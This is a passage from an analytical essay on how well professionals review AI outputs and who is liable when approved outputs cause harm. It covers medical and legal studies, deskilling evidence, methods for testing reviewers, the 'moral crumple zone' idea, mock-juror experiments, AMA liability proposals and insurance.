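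One reason is that doctors also reject good advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 American doctors write treatment plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Each doctor wrote two plans with conventional resources, two with a chatbot and two with any tool they liked. The plans were better with AI, but the doctors often left out appropriate recommendations the chatbot had given them, and they scored lower than many AI systems alone. They would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the chatbot, if they had adopted all of its recommendations.

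Software graded the plans and counted a step as missing if the doctor implied it without writing it down, which probably penalised doctors because they tend to write briefly. Even so, the study complicates the usual advice to be more sceptical of AI, because a more sceptical doctor would catch more of its mistakes but might also discard more of its good suggestions.

### Approval at work

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists during their ordinary work, whereas participants in an experiment have a handful of cases and no queue of patients. The radiologists worked in three departments of a large American hospital, where they used AI tools to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. In all three departments, the tools often contradicted the radiologist's first judgement without giving a reason.

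Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer consistently took the AI's results into account in their final decisions. They worked out what the AI might be responding to and compared it with their own reading. Radiologists in the other two departments did not, and the AI's results had little influence on their decisions. The signed reports would not have shown this difference. The study did not establish which department made the best diagnoses.

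Review can be too fast for the reviewer's skill to matter. At the insurer Cigna, software flagged claims in which the test or treatment did not match a diagnosis the insurer would pay for, and doctors signed the denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Cigna said the software was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that the reviews took place after patients had received treatment. But the company could put a language model's decisions through the same process.

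Lawyers' failures are easier to count because judges write about them. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, usually a case that does not exist. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that blogs about the database.

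Many of these cases had no professional approver. Of the 50 most recent decisions that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. The others included two judges and an arbitrator. In a Georgia criminal case, invented citations made it into a trial judge's order. The state's Supreme Court vacated the order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

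The database cannot show how often lawyers miss AI errors, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. It also undercounts subtler mistakes. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, and the opposing lawyer has good reason to, but it is harder to spot a real case that does not support the argument. A lawyer who files an invented case has probably not checked the citations at all.

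### What review adds as the AI improves

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lets 8 through. To save money, the employer cuts review time, and the reviewer now catches 40% and lets 12 through. The employer then buys an AI that makes half as many errors.

| | AI's errors | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
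| Enough time to review | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 |
| Less time | 20 | 8 (40%) | 12 |
| Less time, better AI | 10 | 4 (40%) | 6 |
| Enough time, better AI | 10 | 6 (60%) | 4 |

If the employer cuts review time and buys the better AI in the same month, the errors that get past review fall from 8 to 6. With the old review time, only 4 would have got through, so the shorter reviews let through 2 more, but the overall drop can hide this. The reviewer now catches 4 errors instead of 12.

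Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the hurried reviewer wrongly changes one in every 100 correct outputs, that adds about 10 errors. With the better AI, that is more than the 4 errors the reviewer caught, so the outputs would be more accurate without review.

The table uses the same catch rate for both AIs when reviewers have the same amount of time. In practice, reviewers may check a better AI's work less carefully. If their catch rate falls to 20%, they miss 8 of its errors, as many as they missed with the old AI when they reviewed carefully.

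Relaxing can even be rational. Lijo models a reviewer who wants to waste as little time as possible overall, including the time it takes other people to deal with missed errors. In the main example, finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average, fixing it takes ten minutes, and a missed error costs ten hours. The best checking time per output is then:

5 minutes × ln(AI's error rate ÷ 0.85%)

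Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 0.85% is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves (5 minutes divided by the 590 minutes saved by catching an error). The reviewer should spend about four minutes on each output if 20 in 1,000 contain errors, and less than one minute if 10 do. Between eight and nine errors get through in both cases. A better AI therefore saves the reviewer time, but it does not reduce the number of mistakes that reach clients until its error rate falls below 0.85%.

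Someone who overestimates an AI will check less and miss more. That general point doesn't depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, though the exact result does. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewing business summaries written by another AI. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each summary and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of summaries instead of none. People might behave differently, but they too have to guess how reliable the system is.

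Someone has to check an AI's outputs to find out whether it still needs checking. In Lijo's example, a firm would need to examine 352 outputs and find no errors before it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%.

### Can approvers keep their skill?

If AI does the work that professionals used to learn from, they may become worse at judging the AI's output. The best-known evidence is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four colonoscopy centres that had started using AI to detect growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% during the three months before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% during the three months after.

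The doctors may have come to depend on the software. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients, or the doctors may have been busier. Bauer relies on this study to estimate how many cases radiologists must work through themselves to stay skilled, so that estimate has the same weakness.

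*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

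| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, those doctors' results once it was removed were about the same as at the start, with no sign that they had learned from the software or lost skill by using it. The experienced doctors did not change significantly, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest decline. The margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

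The two studies leave it uncertain whether using AI for a few months makes an experienced doctor worse. Neither provides much evidence about people who train with AI from the start and never learn to do the work without it.

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, July 2026) compares a profession's pool of experts to shared grazing land, which herders ruin because each gains by adding more animals. A firm that gives its junior work to AI saves the juniors' salaries and can still hire experienced people whom other firms trained. If most firms do this, the profession eventually runs short of people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

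According to Lovett, the data show that people who perform well with AI do not necessarily perform well without it. The Norwegian results fit that pattern, since the less experienced doctors' gains did not last. Lovett treats the decline of a whole profession as a prediction that nobody has yet observed. Labour market studies do find fewer jobs for beginners in some occupations that use a lot of AI, but they do not measure skill.

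The prediction also depends on AI continuing to need human checks in important work. If it does, professional bodies can help prevent the shortage by requiring practice, much as English breast screening requires its readers to examine a set number of mammograms each year. Lovett sees more danger in occupations without strong licensing, such as programming, which have no professional body to do this.

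### What makes review work?

Specific warnings seem to help more than general training. A follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave six cases to 72 doctors with AI training, again with errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a score rating the reliability of its advice in each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Three AI models from different families produced the reliability score, so it would miss any mistake that all three made.

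Different models catch different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting something false. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would matter to a reviewer with limited time.

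People also struggle to catch omissions, and having the original material at hand probably helps. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors in the patient-message simulation caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, while in another study, clinicians who could compare a note with its source caught 50.4%. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

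*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also describes a method that made AI reviewers better at finding omissions in notes of medical consultations. The reviewer lists the important facts from the consultation without looking at the note, then checks whether the note includes each one. Even the best versions caught only about a third of the notes with an omission. A person could use the same method. A radiologist who wrote down "smoker, weight loss" before opening the AI's draft would be more likely to notice that it didn't recommend a CT scan.

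It makes sense for approvers to form their own opinion before they see the AI's, as people often suggest, but this does not fully solve the problem. The dermatology doctors all answered first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers they had given where the AI was wrong.

None of this helps a reviewer who has one second per case, and Utah's draft law would not count such a review. It is hard to know how much time is enough, and employers rarely have to find out.

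Hospitals could test their reviewers by adding known errors to the normal queue and removing them before they do any harm. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags to check whether screeners notice. Planted errors also avoid arguments about what counts as a mistake. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a comparison in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes, and it is hard to tell which was closer to the truth. With planted errors, a hospital could measure what share its reviewers catch and whether that share falls when they have more drafts to approve.

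## Who answers when an approved output causes harm?

Reviewers miss many of an AI's mistakes, so some approved outputs will harm people. Suppose a radiologist signs the AI's normal report on the 61-year-old smoker, and a year later the patient learns that a tumour was visible on the X-ray. The patient could claim against the radiologist, the hospital or the vendor. Each may have a contract or insurance policy that moves the cost to somebody else.

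### Routes to compensation

In a malpractice claim, the patient has to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonable radiologist and that this caused harm. Using AI does not lower the standard. Causation can be hard to prove, because a missed cancer may already have been incurable on the day of the X-ray. A study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim.

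The patient can also sue the hospital, since employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence at work. In England's National Health Service, the hospital is usually the defendant, and a state-run scheme pays. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors with their own insurance, and their contractor status can let the hospital avoid this kind of claim. But a hospital can still be liable for its own negligence, for example if it ignores warnings about its software or sets a reckless threshold.

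Companies have had little success in blaming the AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

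A claim against the vendor would usually be for product liability, which often lets people harmed by a defective product claim from its maker without proving carelessness. According to an article reposted by Ethical Psychology, courts judge physicians and product makers by different standards, and precedents on AI injuries are rare. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A maker of medical products can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, so a doctor's signature gives the vendor a defence.

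Patients in the EU will soon find it easier to hold AI manufacturers liable. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person.

Contracts between vendors and hospitals determine who ultimately pays. Suppose a court awards the smoker $1 million and finds the hospital and vendor equally responsible. The hospital pays $30,000 a year for the software.

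| Contract terms | Vendor pays | Hospital pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about patients' claims | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Vendor's liability to the hospital capped at a year's fees, and the patient collects the whole award from the hospital | $30,000 | $970,000 |
| Hospital promises to cover any claim against the vendor | $0 | $1 million |

The patient gets $1 million in each case if the hospital can pay, but the last two contracts give the vendor much less reason to prevent the next error.

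A contract can also affect whether the injured person gets compensation from the vendor. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

Hospitals can negotiate better terms. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from a malpractice insurance programme, advises them to take advantage of a "buyer's market" by asking the vendor to cover the hospital's losses, carry enough insurance and drop the disclaimers in its terms of use. A large hospital group might get these terms, but a small clinic is more likely to accept the standard contract.

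### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the people who operate automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, because the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and the control room had misled the operators.

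Aviation rules can produce the same result. American regulations make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, even though the autopilot does most of the flying. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be found to have failed. A doctor who approves the output of "assistive" software is in a similar position, because the vendor has said that the doctor must catch its errors.

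Elish was writing about public blame in the United States, not legal liability, but several court cases can test the idea.

The closest match is Britain's Post Office scandal. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post office branches after accounting software called Horizon showed money missing. Branch managers had to declare their accounts correct before they could start a new trading period. This made them answerable for Horizon's figures, though they could not see inside the software to check them and had no good way to reject them. The Post Office made managers repay shortfalls. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and legislation overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

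The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a partial match. Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian, and the company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, although she and Uber shared responsibility for the failure. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she did have some control, because she had been looking at her phone and federal investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

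Juries can divide the blame between a system's user and its maker. In 2025 a Miami jury considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had looked away to find his phone. It held the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months looking for the cause.

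The idea does not fit lawyers who file invented cases well, because they can look up a citation in minutes. It may fit doctors better, but there are hardly any verdicts to examine. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, says he has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits. Michelle Mello told Medical Brief that courts can resolve these disputes, but that early decisions will be inconsistent and the uncertainty will raise costs.

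### Why personal liability might be worth keeping

In Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026), the futurologist Rocky Scopelliti argues that a lawyer's signature means little if the signer cannot be punished. A lawyer owes duties to clients and the court, can explain or reconsider a judgement, and can lose the right to practise. A disciplinary tribunal in England had recently struck off a registered foreign lawyer who used AI-generated quotations and citations while defending a case before it.

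Personal liability also helps a practitioner refuse to approve an output. A radiologist who tells a manager "I could lose my licence over this" has an argument the manager must take seriously. A practitioner with full legal immunity has to rely on conscience and tact.

There is only limited evidence that the threat of being sued makes doctors more careful. In 2020 Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and found that greater malpractice risk was generally not associated with better care. Frakes and Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue. Doctors there spent about 5% less on those patients' hospital care, with no measurable harm to their health. These studies mostly cover doctors who examined the patient themselves, so they are weaker evidence about doctors who could approve an AI draft without reading it and might need a stronger incentive to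 be careful.

The disagreement is partly about what the person who signed could have done differently. Fear of a lawsuit might make a radiologist spend another minute on the X-ray, but it cannot show a doctor a laboratory result that the software left out. That doctor can only order more tests or refuse to use the software, and refusing may not be possible.

Scopelliti recognises that if lawyers must reconstruct an AI's whole analysis to verify it, they lose much of the time it saved. But nobody has clearly defined how much checking short of that is enough.

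### What mock jurors thought

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran two experiments on how AI affects a radiologist's legal position. In the first, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and received different information about the AI. Most of the results below come from Nonalgorithmic, but the two for an AI that also missed the bleed come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

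| What participants were told | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | About half |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |

A radiologist who disagrees with a correct AI is therefore in a worse position than one who had no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI seems much safer. A radiologist worried mainly about lawsuits has a reason to accept every flag, even if that sends more healthy patients for further tests.

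The effect of the false-alarm rate is harder to justify. If half of the flags are correct, a flagged patient has a one-in-two chance of a brain bleed, which is a good reason to look again, but participants seem to have treated the figure as a reason to discount the AI. Vendors and hospitals that publish error rates may protect doctors in court, whether or not the doctors used those rates sensibly.

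The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, concerned a patient with a suspected stroke, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The AI flagged a bleed, but the radiologist saw none, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports how 282 participants judged a radiologist who reached the same wrong conclusion in two versions of a case. Among those who read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. Among those who read that the radiologist had looked once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, 53% thought so.

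A hospital could reduce its legal risk by having radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's result. This takes more time, which removes some of the saving that persuaded the hospital to buy the software. Radiologists may also start giving scans a quick first look mainly for the record.

The participants judged a short written case, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Few malpractice claims reach trial, but the results still matter for settlements, because lawyers decide what to offer partly by predicting what a jury would do.

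A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation of unusual treatment could be sued if the patient comes to harm, Price and colleagues warned in a *JAMA* article summarised by HealthExec. A doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation of the usual treatment would run a similar risk. They expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before punishing doctors for ignoring it. Until then, the usual treatment is the safest choice legally, and a doctor may reject good advice because it is unfamiliar.

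### The AMA wants liability to follow control

The AMA thinks doctors carry too much of the risk. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, an AMA lawyer says liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk of poor AI performance, but that in practice people tend to hold physicians responsible for whatever the AI they use produces. According to Law360, the AMA's president complained in 2024 that guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make doctors solely liable.

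In October 2026 the AMA published a brief that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health-care organisations. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between patients and harm when much of the AI's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief also targets contract clauses that require customers to cover the vendor's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

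A court applying the principle to the smoker's X-ray would ask who had the authority, information and ability to prevent the mistake. The vendor should answer if it knew the software often missed small tumours and did not tell the hospital. The hospital should answer if it gave radiologists only 20 seconds per image. The radiologist should answer if the referral mentioned weight loss and they had time to read it.

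According to Bettelheim, the AMA went further in November, calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and organisations that require the use of a particular tool to answer for its errors.

The phrase "as intended" could decide how much protection doctors get. Vendors commonly instruct clinicians to verify every output. If that counts as the intended use, a doctor who missed an error has arguably not followed the instructions, and would lose protection in the cases the AMA wants covered. If any ordinary use qualifies, the protection could also cover a doctor who approved the report without reading it.

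Assigning responsibility would also require proof of who did what. Yesil (2026), in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*, warns that clinical AI tools often read patient records through a shared account. The hospital may then be unable to show which clinician saw an output, or whether the software or its user was at fault.

The AMA's request is in tension with its defence of doctors' authority. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the AMA published a framework in August insisting that physicians remain central to care. Doctors can reasonably ask to keep decisions they are able to judge and not to be blamed for faults they cannot see. But a broad shield would let them keep the authority to approve while giving them much less to lose if they approve carelessly.

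Other groups also want someone else to take responsibility. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor their own systems. The device makers' association opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. A resolution in the Kentucky Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026) objects that only doctors are sued when an insurer's algorithm leads to harm, while the insurer protects itself by contract.

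### What insurers will cover

Insurers can set conditions before anyone is hurt. Some malpractice insurers already cover only readings that a physician has reviewed, so a doctor's signature is valuable to the hospital even if the AI is more accurate. An insurer can easily confirm that a signature exists, but it would need the hospital's time records to know whether anyone looked at the image.

Other insurers have excluded AI altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability. A law firm with such a policy might have no cover for an AI-drafted contract, even if a partner read every line. The exclusion gives the firm a reason to avoid AI or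 hide its use, but no extra reason to review the draft.

Shumaker's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* advises hospitals to check whether their professional liability insurance covers clinical decisions driven by algorithms.

Insurers worry that many claims could arrive at once. A thousand doctors make different mistakes on different days, so an insurer can predict their combined cost fairly well. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, one faulty update could harm patients at all of them in the same week.

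New insurance policies cover an AI system's performance without requiring a person to review each output. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy can pay out if an AI performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with audits of AI agents against its own standard.

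An insurer that tests an AI system and can decline to cover it comes close to approving it at the system level. Unlike most hospital committees, it loses its own money if it is wrong, but only on errors that lead to successful claims. The NSO slides list factors that affect the legal risk of an AI tool, including how easily the patient could prove negligence and whether the patient's characteristics would make the case attractive to a lawyer. Lawyers often prefer clients with high lost earnings, so an insurer could rationally worry less about a tool used mainly on retired or poor patients.

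### How liability changes who wants to approve

People want the authority to approve AI outputs when it brings them income or control, and they avoid it when they expect to pay for errors they can't prevent. The liability rule therefore affects who seeks that authority.

| Rule | Who gains a reason to hold approval | Who gains a reason to avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person who signs pays | Practitioners with enough time to review and a fee for doing so | Practitioners with long queues |
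| The employer pays for its staff | Managers, who can decide how much review is worth buying | Hospitals without good insurance |
| The vendor pays for defects, even if a doctor signed | Vendors with accurate systems, which may prefer to control how customers use them | Vendors with weaker systems |
| The contract returns the loss to the customer | Vendors, since their decisions cost them little | Hospitals that read the contract |
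| Doctors are protected if they used the tool as intended | Doctors, who keep the fee and lose much of the risk | Vendors and hospitals, which face more of the claims |
| Insurance covers only reviewed outputs | Practitioners, because the hospital needs their signature | Vendors of autonomous systems |

Utah's draft law would let patients sue whoever controls an AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output, which could discourage hospitals from adjusting their software. Suppose a hospital's data team discovers that the standard threshold misses too many tumours among its older patients. Changing the threshold might make the hospital a controller, whereas leaving it alone might keep the claim with the vendor. To avoid discouraging such changes, the law would also have to hold hospitals responsible for keeping a threshold they knew was dangerous.
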